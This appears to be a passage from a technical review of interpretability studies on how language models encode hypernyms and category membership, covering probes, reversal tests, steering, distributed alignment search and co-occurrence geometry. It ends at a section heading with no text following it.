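Ravichander and colleagues asked in 2020 whether BERT's apparent knowledge of hypernyms was systematic. They gave it prompts such as "A robin is a ___" and checked which of nine categories it rated most likely: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower or vegetable. If the knowledge is systematic, a model that completes this prompt correctly should also complete "Robins are ___" correctly, so they tested plural versions of all 576 prompts.

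| Method | Singular | Plural | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full prompt | 67.5% | 44.1% | 36.6% |
| BERT, only the noun and a blank | 30.6% | 39.8% | 20.7% |
| Category with the highest word2vec cosine | 60.6% | 54.7% | 43.8% |

In the plural, BERT did only about 4 points better with the full prompt than with the bare noun, and its top prediction for "Cars are ___" was "trees". Cosine similarity between fixed word vectors did better than BERT in the plural and was more consistent between singular and plural. Three of the five frames in the attention experiment are plural, so that experiment may mix sentences BERT handles well with sentences it handles badly.

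BERT reached 78.3% on pairs that occur on Wikipedia in the form "[hyponym] is a [hypernym]". Ravichander and colleagues suspect that this score came partly from memorized training sentences.

Their probe experiment, discussed earlier for its lexical split, was also an early form of category shuffling. Each false pair joined a noun to a wrong category of the same broad kind, such as "skyscraper" to "vehicle" instead of "building". A probe given only the category's vector scored about 48%, no better than guessing, so the category's generality didn't reveal which pairs were true. Given both words, the probe scored 58.5% on categories that weren't in its training data, and a probe on fixed word vectors scored 58.2%. This test is hard because there are only nine categories, so the probe can train on only a few before being tested on new ones. Still, the results give no sign that BERT's vectors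 contained a general pattern for "is a" that fixed vectors lacked.

### Swapping the two words

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, ran a reversal test on three models that predict text from left to right: Pythia-70M (6 layers, 70 million parameters), GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters), and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers, 8 billion parameters).

They took 1,000 pairs each of hypernyms, hyponyms, synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, and added 1,000 random pairs. About two-thirds of the words were nouns, and the rest verbs and adjectives. They used a lexical split, with a fifth of the pairs for testing, and put every pair into three frames, such as "The word A relates to B" and "Consider A and B together". None of these frames states that A is a B. "The word dog relates to animal" and "The word animal relates to dog" are both true and about equally natural,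 so this design avoids the odd sentences that complicate the BERT study.

At each layer, Diera and Scherp averaged a sentence's token vectors and trained a linear probe on the average to classify the relation. If every word had a fixed vector, the average would be the same for both orders of a pair. The probe can therefore distinguish the orders only if the model has computed something that depends on word order.

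For the reversal test, they used the hypernym, hyponym and random pairs. They swapped the two words in each test pair and also swapped the correct labels, so that a reversed hypernym pair counted as a hyponym pair and vice versa. Random pairs stayed random. The table shows the accuracy before and after the swap, at the best layer:

| Original label | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
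| Hypernym | .69 → .60 | .71 → .63 | .88 → .81 |
| Hyponym | .67 → .43 | .74 → .45 | .89 → .65 |
| Random | .67 → .64 | .75 → .71 | .91 → .91 |

A probe that detected only whether two words were related would give both orders of a pair the same label. It would be right in at most one order, so its two accuracies could add up to at most 1. On Llama they add up to 1.69 for the hypernym pairs and 1.54 for the hyponym pairs, so the probe must have been right in both orders for at least 69% and 54% of them. For Pythia-70M, the minimums are only 29% and 10%. These minimums assume that both accuracies come from the same layer. Diera and Scherp mention that the best layer often differed between the two orders, so the minimums may not hold exactly.

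Similarity alone can't produce this result, because it is the same in both orders. The same goes for the identity of the words.

Diera and Scherp conclude that the models favour hypernymy over hyponymy, because accuracy dropped less for the hypernym pairs. But the correct label for a reversed hyponym pair is "hypernym". Regrouped by correct label, Llama's results look different:

| Correct label | Original pairs | Reversed pairs |
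|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | .88 | .65 |
| Hyponym | .89 | .81 |

On this view, the probe applied the label "hypernym" less accurately to reversed pairs, possibly because the two sets contain different sorts of words. If the hyponym pairs tend to start from broader nouns, for example, their reversals won't look much like the hypernym pairs in the training data. The difference between the rows may then have little to do with how the model represents the two relations.

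The labels are also inconsistent. Diera and Scherp list (dog, animal) as a hypernym pair in their overview, but when they describe the reversal test, they give that label to "The word animal relates to dog", so it is unclear which order was easier. The test still works, since it only requires the label to change when the order does.

### What a change of order can't rule out

Let g(w) be how general a word is. A detector that compares the two positions would compute

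$$d(A,B)=g(B)-g(A)$$

If the words change places, d keeps its size and changes its sign, so the detector would correctly switch from "hypernym" to "hyponym" without any information about whether A is a kind of B. A rule based on word frequency would also switch. Bott and colleagues found that the more frequent word is the hypernym in most WordNet pairs, and a rule that picks that word makes the same choice whichever word comes first.

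Such a detector couldn't recognise the random pairs by itself, but most of them are unrelated, so a probe could combine it with a check for whether the words are related. That probe would wrongly classify (whale, fish) as a hypernym pair. To rule out this strategy, researchers would have to add false pairs whose words are similar but differ in generality, and test them in both orders.

Cao and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a pair as correct only if the probe predicts the right relation in one order and the reverse relation in the other. They also never train the probe on the same pair in both orders. None of their models scored above .20 on any relation after they subtracted the score of their random-vector control. Llama's best score was .18, for hypernymy.

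That is far below the minimums calculated above, but the tasks differ. Cao and colleagues' probe chooses among seven options, and its two words always come from different sentences, so the model never processes them together. Diera and Scherp put both words in one sentence, where attention can bring information about the first word to the second. Part of the direction signal in their results may arise only when the model compares the words while processing that sentence, and not be stored in each word's vector.

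### Attention, full layers and sparse features

Diera and Scherp also compared three places in each layer: the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward network that follows it, and the full output passed to the next layer. The full output generally gave the highest accuracy. Attention output did better in only a few cases, mainly for hyponyms in the two smaller models. The BERT study used attention weights, not attention outputs, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. But if BERT is similar, a study of attention alone leaves out much of the information available in the model.

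They then tried to change the signal with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. The list had 32,768 entries. For each relation, they picked the features with the largest weights in a linear probe, 256 of them for Llama, and did two things:

1. They added a relation's features to random pairs. For hypernymy on Llama, the share of pairs that the probe assigned to that relation rose by 69 percentage points.
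2. They set the features to zero in true pairs. The probe then stopped giving the correct label for 35% of the hypernym pairs.

For hyponyms, the figures were 75 points and 41%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect.

These causal interventions change the probe's input, and Diera and Scherp measured their effect on the probe. They chose the features because the probe relied on them, so it isn't surprising that changing them changed the probe's answer. The result wasn't guaranteed, though, since the same procedure changed the answer for at most 9% of the random pairs on GPT-2. They didn't check whether Llama's next word changed, and they say they make no claim about it.

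### Choosing among equally general categories

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's vector for something shows which category it belongs to when all the candidate categories are at the same level of the hierarchy. They used five hierarchies: organisms, persons, organisations, research topics and locations. Each child is directly below its parent, as "panther" is below "Carnivora". The organisms are most similar to the noun pairs in the BERT study. The persons are individuals such as Lionel Messi, and the relation between locations is "part of" instead of "is a".

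Their method assumes that a simple linear map can approximate what the model computes between the child and its parent. For Llama 3.1 8B, it works like this:

1. Take the child's vector s at layer 12 and the parent's vector o at layer 21.
2. Measure how o changes in response to small changes in s. Averaged over eight training examples, this gives a matrix W and a constant b for the approximation

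$$o\approx Ws+b$$

3. Run the map backwards from each parent c, keeping only the strongest 160 of its 4,096 dimensions. With W⁺ for this approximate inverse, the result is a direction in the space of child vectors:

$$v_c\propto W^{+}(o_c-b)$$

4. For a new child with vector a, choose the parent for which the product v_c · a is largest.

The researchers trained a separate map for each level of each hierarchy and kept whole branches out of the training data. In the location hierarchy, for instance, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The map can't have memorised that Osaka belongs to Japan, because neither was in its training data. It can still calculate a direction for Japan from the model's vector for "Japan".

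Across four models, this procedure found the right parent with an average accuracy of .74 to .84. Sakata and colleagues included only pairs for which the model had already chosen the right parent in a multiple-choice question, so these figures measure how well the procedure recovers facts the models know, not how much the models know.

A detector of general words can't pick out the right parent for each child. All the candidates are equally deep in the hierarchy, so "mammal" has no advantage over "bird" or "fish" just for being broad. Depth measures generality only roughly, but small differences in generality between candidates would hardly identify the right one for each child.

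The researchers added a shuffled control, in which every child received a wrong parent from the same level as its "correct" answer. Accuracy fell to between .007 and .018. This looks like a dramatic contrast, but they shuffled only the labels used for scoring, without fitting a new map. If the map finds the true parent with accuracy p, the score against wrong parents can't be higher than 1 − p. If its mistakes are spread evenly over m candidates, the expected score is

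$$\frac{1-p}{m-1}$$

With an accuracy of .75 and 25 candidates, that is about .010. A high score with the true parents therefore almost guarantees a very low score with shuffled ones. The map's accuracy among equally general categories in a branch not used to fit it is stronger evidence. Fitting new maps to shuffled pairs would be a better control, because it would show how well the method can learn arbitrary assignments.

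### Changing the model's answer

Sakata and colleagues, unlike Diera and Scherp, checked whether their directions affect what the model predicts. Given "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the vector for "Paris" and added the one for Germany. At every layer, they replaced the vector h with

$$h+\beta\,|h|\,(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}})$$

where β sets the strength of the change. The steering succeeded if the model then considered "Germany" more likely than "France". As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions.

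| Model | Accuracy in finding the parent | Steering success | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | .84 | .57 | .0034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .75 | .56 | .0014 |
| Qwen3 8B | .81 | .47 | .0012 |
| Qwen3 14B | .74 | .35 | .0136 |

The random directions show that a change of this size doesn't simply scramble the prediction, but they are a weak baseline. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so hardly any of the change points towards Germany. Directions from simpler methods are a fairer comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, the weights of an ordinary linear classifier achieved .35, and the average vector of a parent's children achieved .16. The linear map does better than both, but methods that don't model the step from child to parent achieve part of its success.

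Adding the direction for Germany might also only make the word "Germany" more likely. To see whether the effect extends to related facts, Sakata and colleagues changed only the country of a place and asked the model about its region and continent. If Tokyo moves from Japan to France, the answers should change to Western Europe and Europe. In the location tests on Llama 3.1 8B, when all three answers should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the model kept the right region and continent 85% of the time.

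This effect is more than the promotion of one word, because the change contained no direction calculated for "Europe". It could still be a broad shift towards things that texts associate with France. The continent changed more often than the country, which fits a broad shift better than an update that starts with the country and then moves up to the continent. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the model rewrites the whole chain.

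On Qwen3 14B, the map found the right parent for organisms with 76% accuracy, but steering succeeded in only 12% of cases. Probe accuracy alone would not have revealed this gap. These figures come from multiple-choice prompts, however, and steering success seems to depend heavily on the prompt. With plain examples of the form "X is a Y" (or "X is part of Y" for locations), average steering success on the same model was about 62%, compared with 35% for multiple choice.

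A similar gap appeared between the early and later layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Changing only layers 1 to 10 gave a success rate of .40, while changing layers 12 to 21 gave .04. Yet the map reads the child's vector at layer 12. By that point the model has probably passed the relevant information to later tokens, and what remains can still be read but has little further effect.

### The most similar parent is usually the right one

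Shuffling keeps the candidate parents equally general, but it doesn't make them equally similar to the child. Osaka appears in many more texts with Japan than with Iraq, and a panther is more like other carnivores than like birds. Someone who knew only these associations would often choose the right parent. The map could be a good way to measure these associations, since its last step picks the parent whose direction has the largest product with the child's vector.

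One of Sakata and colleagues' baselines partly addresses this. It represents each parent by the average vector of its children, so it chooses the category whose members are most like the new child. On Llama 3.1 8B, its average accuracy was .39, about half that of the linear map. But raw products between a transformer's vectors are a crude measure of similarity, because the vectors tend to share one dominant direction. The map may do better only because it finds the parts of the vectors that carry similarity.

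A stricter version would give each child a wrong parent that is as general as the right one and about as similar to the child, as in (whale, fish). In one published error of this kind, the map on Llama 3.1 8B correctly put "dolphin" under Cetacea, the group that contains whales and dolphins, but gave "fish" instead of "mammal" at the next level up.

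## Do models' answers follow category membership or similarity?

Models' answers follow both. Rodriguez and colleagues told four language models that a category of things has an invented property, then asked whether something else has it. The models usually answered yes for members of the category and no for everything else. But their answers were less certain for unusual members, such as a hose among garden tools, and for non-members that resemble the category, such as a spear. The researchers also found an effect of similarity in the activations that control these answers.

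### Birds, robins and penguins

If all birds have some property, then robins have it and so do penguins. Sloman (1998), in *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree*, found that people don't consistently reason this way. For example, participants judged the argument that all stereos have parts made of germanium because all electronic equipment does. They often failed to apply the rule that members of a category share its properties, even though they agreed that stereos are electronic equipment. Their judgements tended to be proportional to how similar the two categories were. Participants also extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins.

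Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for how people know that a robin is an animal. One is that memory stores links like those in WordNet, from "robin" to "bird" and from "bird" to "animal". The other is that people compare features, such as that robins move and breathe as animals do. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic tested these explanations in *Semantic Memory Redux*, using invented categories so that nobody could have already memorised facts like "whales are mammals". If people follow links, they should take longer to confirm a relation that spans more of them. Response times showed this pattern in only one of four experiments, the one in which people had learned the hierarchy as pairs of new category names. The researchers conclude that people can use a stored hierarchy but avoid it whenever possible.

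Researchers can tell whether someone relies on category or similarity only when the two lead to different answers. *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences* describes a classic example by Gelman and Markman, in which children made inferences about a swallow from either a flamingo or a bat. The swallow looks more like the bat but belongs to the same category as the flamingo, and the children relied on the category. Sloutsky and Fisher objected that the children had heard category labels, and that a shared label may make two animals seem more alike. The experiments on language models have a similar problem, because a measure of similarity can already include information about categories.

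### Why use an invented property?

A model may predict that robins can fly from training text about robins, without using the fact that they are birds. This problem arose when *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 models on real properties. It compared sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly", and counted a model as correct if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after "robin".

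COMPS also varied how similar the false noun was to the true one. For "has striped patterns", which is true of zebras, the false nouns were:

| How the researchers chose the false noun | Result |
|---|---|
| Closest to "zebra" in WordNet | horse |
| Most properties in common with zebras | deer |
| Highest cosine with "zebra" | giraffe |
| At random | bat |

Accuracy fell by as much as 25 percentage points when the false noun was similar, and the three kinds of similarity had about the same effect. With similar nouns, the best model scored 76%, only slightly better than the 71% the weakest model scored with random nouns. These are older models, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

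Misra and colleagues introduced an invented animal to rule out memorised sentences: "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." Average accuracy was 69%, slightly higher than for the plain sentences about animals. But it dropped to 47%, about the same as guessing, when another sentence, such as "A dax is a penguin", separated the two. The models may therefore have relied mostly on associations between nearby words, such as "robin" and "fly".

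Rodriguez and colleagues kept the real nouns and invented the property. For example, a model is told that birds are daxable and asked whether robins are. Its training data is unlikely to connect the property to either noun, so its answer has to depend on how the two nouns are related, which could be by category membership, similarity or both.

### How four models answered

The four models were Google's Gemma 2 in two sizes (2 and 9 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

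$$P_{\text{rel}}(\text{yes})=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

A value above 0.5 counted as a yes. The questions came in two sets, one with false pairs chosen by the similarity of word-sense vectors and the other with false pairs chosen by SPoSE, the measure based on human judgements. The table shows the share of correct answers and the rank correlation between P_rel(yes) and similarity:

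| Model | Correct, word-sense | Correlation, word-sense | Correct, SPoSE | Correlation, SPoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | .84 | .26 | .79 | .59 |
| Mistral 7B | .84 | .42 | .80 | .62 |
| Llama 3 8B | .86 | .37 | .79 | .68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .90 | .34 | .85 | .65 |

The choice of property made little difference. Accuracy changed by at most .01 when half the questions used "have feps" instead of "are daxable". The models correctly answered no 83 to 98% of the time when the two halves of a question mentioned different properties, so they weren't just answering yes whenever the nouns belonged together.

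Could a model get these scores from similarity alone? The sizes of the test sets give an upper limit. The median split leaves two kinds of conflict pair: dissimilar members, like the hose, and similar non-members, like the spear. The two kinds are equally common, because half of all pairs are members and half are above the median. Now suppose a rule says yes whenever similarity is above some cutoff. A cutoff below the median accepts every similar non-member, and a cutoff above it rejects every dissimilar member. Either way, the rule gets at least half of the conflict pairs wrong. If f is the share of conflict pairs, then

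$$\text{highest possible accuracy}=1-\frac{f}{2}$$

The 1,018 test questions include 482 conflict pairs by word-sense similarity and 347 by SPoSE, so the limits are about 76% and 83%. All four models beat the limit for word-sense similarity, so they must have used something else as well. Only Gemma 2 9B beat the limit for SPoSE. The other three models' accuracy on this set neither shows nor rules out that they relied on similarity.

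The correlations are hard to interpret because a model that answered strictly by category would also show a positive correlation if members were, on average, more similar to their category than non-members. SPoSE similarity agrees with category membership in 66% of the test questions, compared with 53% for word-sense similarity, so the SPoSE correlations would probably be higher even if similarity had no separate effect on the answers.

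### Members and non-members, similar and dissimilar

A clearer way to see the effect of similarity is to compare members with members and non-members with non-members. Rodriguez and colleagues give these values of P_rel(yes) for Gemma 2 9B:

| | Garden tool (SPoSE) | Sea animal (word-sense) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar member | shovel, .99 | whale, .99 |
| Dissimilar member | hose, .76 | coral, .74 |
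| Similar non-member | spear, .55 | aquarium, .42 |
| Dissimilar non-member | ham, .01 | rack, .05 |

Neither category membership nor similarity alone explains the model's answers. The shovel and the hose are both garden tools, but the model was more confident about the shovel. It was also more confident about the hose than the spear, even though the spear is more similar to garden tools. The sea animals show the same pattern.

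As in these examples, the averages over all pairs were mostly above 0.5 for members, whether similar or not, and mostly below 0.5 for non-members. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average for similar non-members was above 0.5 in the SPoSE set. It tended to answer yes when people would group the non-member with the category, as they might group a bee with birds.

A lower value for the hose could come from comparing it with other garden tools or from lower confidence that a hose is a garden tool. Sloman's participants had confirmed the category relation, which rules out the second explanation for them. The equivalent check for a model would be to ask it whether a hose is a garden tool and keep only the pairs it answers correctly.

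Rodriguez and colleagues also reversed the questions for true pairs, asking, for example, whether birds are daxable given that robins are. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a property of robins needn't belong to all birds. The models changed from yes to no in only 24% (Gemma 2 2B) to 49% (Gemma 2 9B) of cases. Similarity may explain the low rate of change, as it is the same in both directions, but people also generalise from robins to birds when they have no other information. Rewording the prompt raised the figure for Gemma 2 2B from 24% to 55%.

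### Distributed alignment search

To study what happens inside the models, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, or DAS. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, developed this method to test whether a network works like a simple program that someone has written down. It is a causal intervention, and works as follows:

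1. Draw a causal graph of the supposed program. Here, the two nouns determine whether "B is a kind of A" is true, and that determines the answer. The goal is to find where the model stores this true-or-false value.
2. Choose two questions, a base and a source. Run the model on both and record its activations at the same layer and token position.
3. Rotate both vectors, which means describing them with a new set of axes. A rotation loses no information and can be undone.
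4. Replace some of the base's rotated coordinates with those of the source. Then undo the rotation and let the model finish answering the base question.
5. Compare the answer with what the graph predicts. Adjust the rotation to make them agree more often, without changing the model itself, and repeat with many pairs of questions.

With R for the rotation and m for a list that has a 1 for each coordinate to replace and a 0 for the rest, the new vector is

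$$h^{*}=R^{-1}\big(m\circ R\,h_{\text{source}}+(1-m)\circ R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The replaced coordinates form a subspace, a part of the vector space that may involve every neuron a little. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. Ordinary activation patching replaces the original activations directly, so it can miss a value that is spread over many neurons.

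Suppose the base asks whether orchids are daxable, given that birds are. The source asks the same about robins. The graph has "false" for the orchids and "true" for the robins, so after the swap the model should say yes to the question about orchids. Here is an invented example with only two neurons, in which the model says yes if the difference between them is positive:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
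|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (birds, orchids) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Source (birds, robins) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Base after the swap | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The sum and the difference are, apart from their scale, the axes produced by rotating the two neurons' axes 45 degrees. The swap replaces the difference with its value for robins and keeps the sum fixed, so the answer changes to yes while whatever the sum represents stays the same. Copying only one of the neurons would have changed the sum too.

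The model's score is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which its answer matches the graph's:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{\text{swaps with the predicted answer}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means every possible intervention has the same effect in the graph as in the network. In the robin experiment, the graph always predicts the correct answer to the source question. The base and source have the same correct answer in about half of random pairings, so a swap that had no effect would score about .5.

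In the original method, researchers choose how many coordinates to swap. Rodriguez and colleagues used a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) that learns this number along with the rotation. The variant starts with values between 0 and 1 in the list m and gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1.

### What the four settings test

Rodriguez and colleagues ran DAS in four settings:

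| Setting | Pairs used for training | Pairs used for testing | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | All kinds | All kinds | Where the model stores its judgement |
| Control | All kinds, with "chart" for yes and "view" for no | All kinds | Whether the search can produce arbitrary answers |
| Ambiguous | Similar members, dissimilar non-members | The same kinds, then conflict pairs | Which clue the search picks up if both work |
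| Unambiguous | All kinds | Conflict pairs only | Whether similarity still matters after balanced training |

In the balanced setting, swaps at the first noun ("birds") had little effect, which makes sense because these models process text from left to right, so the vector for "birds" can't contain information about a later noun. Swaps at the last token of the second noun worked much better, at around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Swaps at the final token of the question also worked well.

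The control setting is necessary because the search is very flexible. The rotation matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million entries, and the researchers trained it on only 3,000 questions. Geiger and colleagues had shown that DAS can raise the score even in a network with random weights, if the network is large enough.

Control scores were always lower than balanced ones, but sometimes only slightly. For Mistral with SPoSE, the best control score was .77, against .83 in the balanced setting. The model doesn't normally answer with "chart" or "view", so the search must have found a way to influence those words. However, the score only compared their probabilities with each other, and the swaps never made either word the model's top prediction. The control shows that some of a high score can come from the search itself.

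In the ambiguous setting, the search could succeed by using either category or similarity. With SPoSE, Mistral reached .91 on new pairs of the same kinds, but no more than .59 on conflict pairs. With word-sense vectors, its best scores were .93 on the new pairs and .81 on the conflict pairs. All four models did substantially worse on the conflict pairs, so the search had at least partly used similarity. But this might only show that similarity was an easy way to succeed on the training pairs.

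The unambiguous setting removes that option, because balanced training includes conflict pairs and so rewards a search that goes by category. These are the highest scores for each model:

| Model | Word-sense: all pairs | Word-sense: conflict pairs | SPoSE: all pairs | SPoSE: conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | .86 | .81 | .80 | .63 |
| Mistral 7B | .88 | .85 | .83 | .65 |
| Llama 3 8B | .87 | .82 | .80 | .63 |
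| Gemma 2 9B | .90 | .85 | .85 | .67 |

### Why the drop depends on the similarity measure

The drop is 3 to 5 points with word-sense vectors and 17 or 18 with SPoSE. Part of the reason is how many conflict pairs the full test sets contain. They make up 47% of the word-sense set, so they have already lowered its overall score, but only 34% of the SPoSE set. If the overall score is a weighted average of conflict pairs and the rest, then

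$$\text{gap between the two kinds of pair}=\frac{\text{drop}}{1-f}$$

This gives a gap of roughly 6 to 9 points for word-sense vectors and 26 or 27 for SPoSE, so the mix of pairs explains little of the difference.

The false pairs are probably more important. Some of the "similar" non-members in the word-sense set, like the headlight and the aquarium, are only related to the category, so a model can reject them fairly easily. The non-members in the SPoSE set, like the bee, are harder to reject because people find them similar to real members.

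Wrong labels may add to the drop, especially for categories without clear boundaries, such as "breakfast" and "home decor". If a food that people eat in the morning isn't listed under "breakfast", a model that reasonably answers yes is marked wrong.

### Are category and similarity entangled?

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in these models. The strongest evidence comes from the unambiguous setting, where a third to a half of the training pairs were conflict pairs. Even then, the search did not find a subspace that handled SPoSE conflict pairs well in any of the four models.

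But the drop could also come from the models' own mistakes. The score compares the model's answer with the correct one, so if a model wrongly classifies spears as garden tools, a swap that transfers this classification perfectly counts as a failure. Wu and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy at the task mostly limits its IIA. The balanced scores above are very close to the models' ordinary accuracy. For Gemma 2 9B, the two are identical, at .90 and .85.

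A rough estimate for Mistral shows how much this could matter. Suppose it answers 91% of the non-conflict SPoSE pairs correctly, which is the score it reached on such pairs in the ambiguous setting. Its accuracy over all SPoSE pairs was .80, and about 34% of them were conflict pairs, so its accuracy on these would be

$$\frac{0.80-0.66\times0.91}{0.34}\approx0.59$$

A subspace that carried Mistral's judgements perfectly would therefore score about .59 on conflict pairs, and the actual score was .65. The lower score on conflict pairs may therefore reflect what the answers had already shown, which is that the model makes more mistakes when category and similarity conflict. To learn something new from the swaps, researchers could use only the conflict pairs that the model answers correctly.

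Another possibility is that the search found a subspace that mixes category with similarity, although the model stores them separately elsewhere. DAS is trained to find coordinates that produce the right answers, whether or not they contain only one kind of information. At the final token, for example, it may have found a representation of the yes-or-no answer, which category and similarity could both influence from different places in the model. Rodriguez and colleagues also tested one position and one layer at a time, so they could have missed a category signal spread over several.

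An earlier experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows that a high score can be misleading. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ only by a hypernym or hyponym. For example, "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car". Using DAS, they found a subspace with a perfect score for the variable "the first word implies the second". They then found that this subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with scores of up to .98, so it stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

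The same kind of second search would be a good test of entanglement in Gemma and Llama. If either model's subspace could be split into one part that followed category and another that followed similarity, the two would be mixed but separable. If no such split worked, the case for entanglement would be stronger, but only for the places and the kind of subspace searched.

One result suggests that the subspace carries more than similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues took swaps that had correctly changed a no to a yes and applied them to the reversed questions. If the subspace carried only similarity, the swaps should have worked just as well. Swaps at the last token of the second noun still produced a yes in 71 to 77% of cases for Gemma 2 2B, but in only 7 or 8% for Gemma 2 9B. In the larger model, at least, what the swap transferred seems to depend on the order of the nouns. This isn't conclusive,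 because reversing a question also puts a different noun at the swap position.

### Teaching a model new categories

Nobody can say exactly what a model's training text contained about real nouns such as "robin" and "bee". Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing the things as well as the properties. They named eight made-up entities and arranged them in a hierarchy with three levels of branching. They never gave the models the hierarchy itself, but entities that were closer together in it shared more properties. They then added sentences about these properties to the training text for two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2.

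One extra property appeared with only a single entity. For that entity's closest neighbour, the trained models gave this property a higher probability than properties from other branches. This advantage disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties, so the models had learned from shared properties which entities belonged together. The advantage was smaller in larger models trained on the same data, possibly because they memorised individual facts faster.

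After training, the vectors for entities from the same category were also more similar to each other, and the closer two entities were in the hierarchy, the more similar their vectors were. In OLMo 2 1B, a clustering program could reconstruct the whole hierarchy from these similarities after training, but not before.

As these models learned the categories, they also came to treat members of the same category as similar. That makes it less surprising that Rodriguez and colleagues found category membership and similarity so hard to separate. But the invented hierarchy has no equivalent of the penguin or the bee, because the entities with the most properties in common always belong to the same category. It therefore can't show whether a model would follow category membership or similarity if they led to different answers.

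## If co-occurrence produces hierarchy, what does a similarity control rule out?

A similarity control rules out only explanations based on the similarity score it matches. If true and false pairs have the same cosine, a measurement that still separates them must depend on something else, but that could be another fact about how people use the words, because a cosine reduces two whole vectors to one number. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show how much information such facts can contain by deriving the layout of an entire taxonomy from counts of which words occur near each other.

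### From word counts to a taxonomy

Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other in a text, and let P_i and P_j be the probabilities of the two words on their own. If the words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i times P_j. Nava and Wyart measure the departure from this with

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they occur together more often. It always lies between −2 and 2. Nava and Wyart calculated it from English Wikipedia, counting pairs of words up to 16 places apart and giving closer pairs more weight.

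Word2vec training approximately finds vectors whose dot products reproduce the numbers in M, so Nava and Wyart skipped the training and calculated their word2vec-style vectors directly from M.

They then compared M with the number of steps between two nouns in WordNet. To get a clean tree, they left out ambiguous words and gave each noun a single parent. The average of M fell roughly exponentially with the distance d:

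$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

Individual pairs vary around this average, but the proof ignores the variation and treats M as a function of distance alone. It also assumes a symmetrical tree, such as this one from the paper:

```
organism
├── plant
│   ├── flower
│   └── tree
└── animal
    ├── bird
    └── fish
```

The main directions of the word vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, and multiplying it by M scales every number by the same factor, called its eigenvalue. Directions with larger eigenvalues account for more of the word vectors.

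The proof relies mainly on symmetry. Suppose "bird" has the value 1, "fish" has −1 and every other word has 0. Multiplying by M changes the value of "bird" to f(0) − f(2), or 1.80, and that of "fish" to −1.80. Every other word is as far from "bird" as from "fish", so the two contributions cancel and its value stays at 0. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.80, and it separates birds from fish.

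The split between plants and animals combines two patterns. One contrasts "plant" with "animal", and the other contrasts "flower" and "tree" with "bird" and "fish". With the fitted numbers, M acts on these two patterns as the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.80&0.74\\0.74&2.11\end{pmatrix}$$

whose larger eigenvalue is 2.71. The 1.80 in its corner is the number that governs the split between birds and fish. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix can't be smaller than that of such a corner, so the broad split always ranks at least as high as the narrow one. Nava and Wyart prove this for trees of any depth, as long as f is positive and falls with distance. The top-ranked eigenvector has the same sign for every word and doesn't split the tree at all.

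To test the prediction, they sampled trees of 15 nouns from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting noun, and compared the predicted directions with the real ones. The match was clearly better than when they shuffled the words. This held for both the word2vec-style vectors and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, a Google model from the generation before Gemma 2. Unembeddings are the fixed vectors a model uses to score each token as a possible next one.

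The agreement was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, though still stronger than after shuffling. Most of the probes and interventions in newer models used internal activations like these, so the theory explains less about them than about unembeddings.

### A functional account of the same vectors

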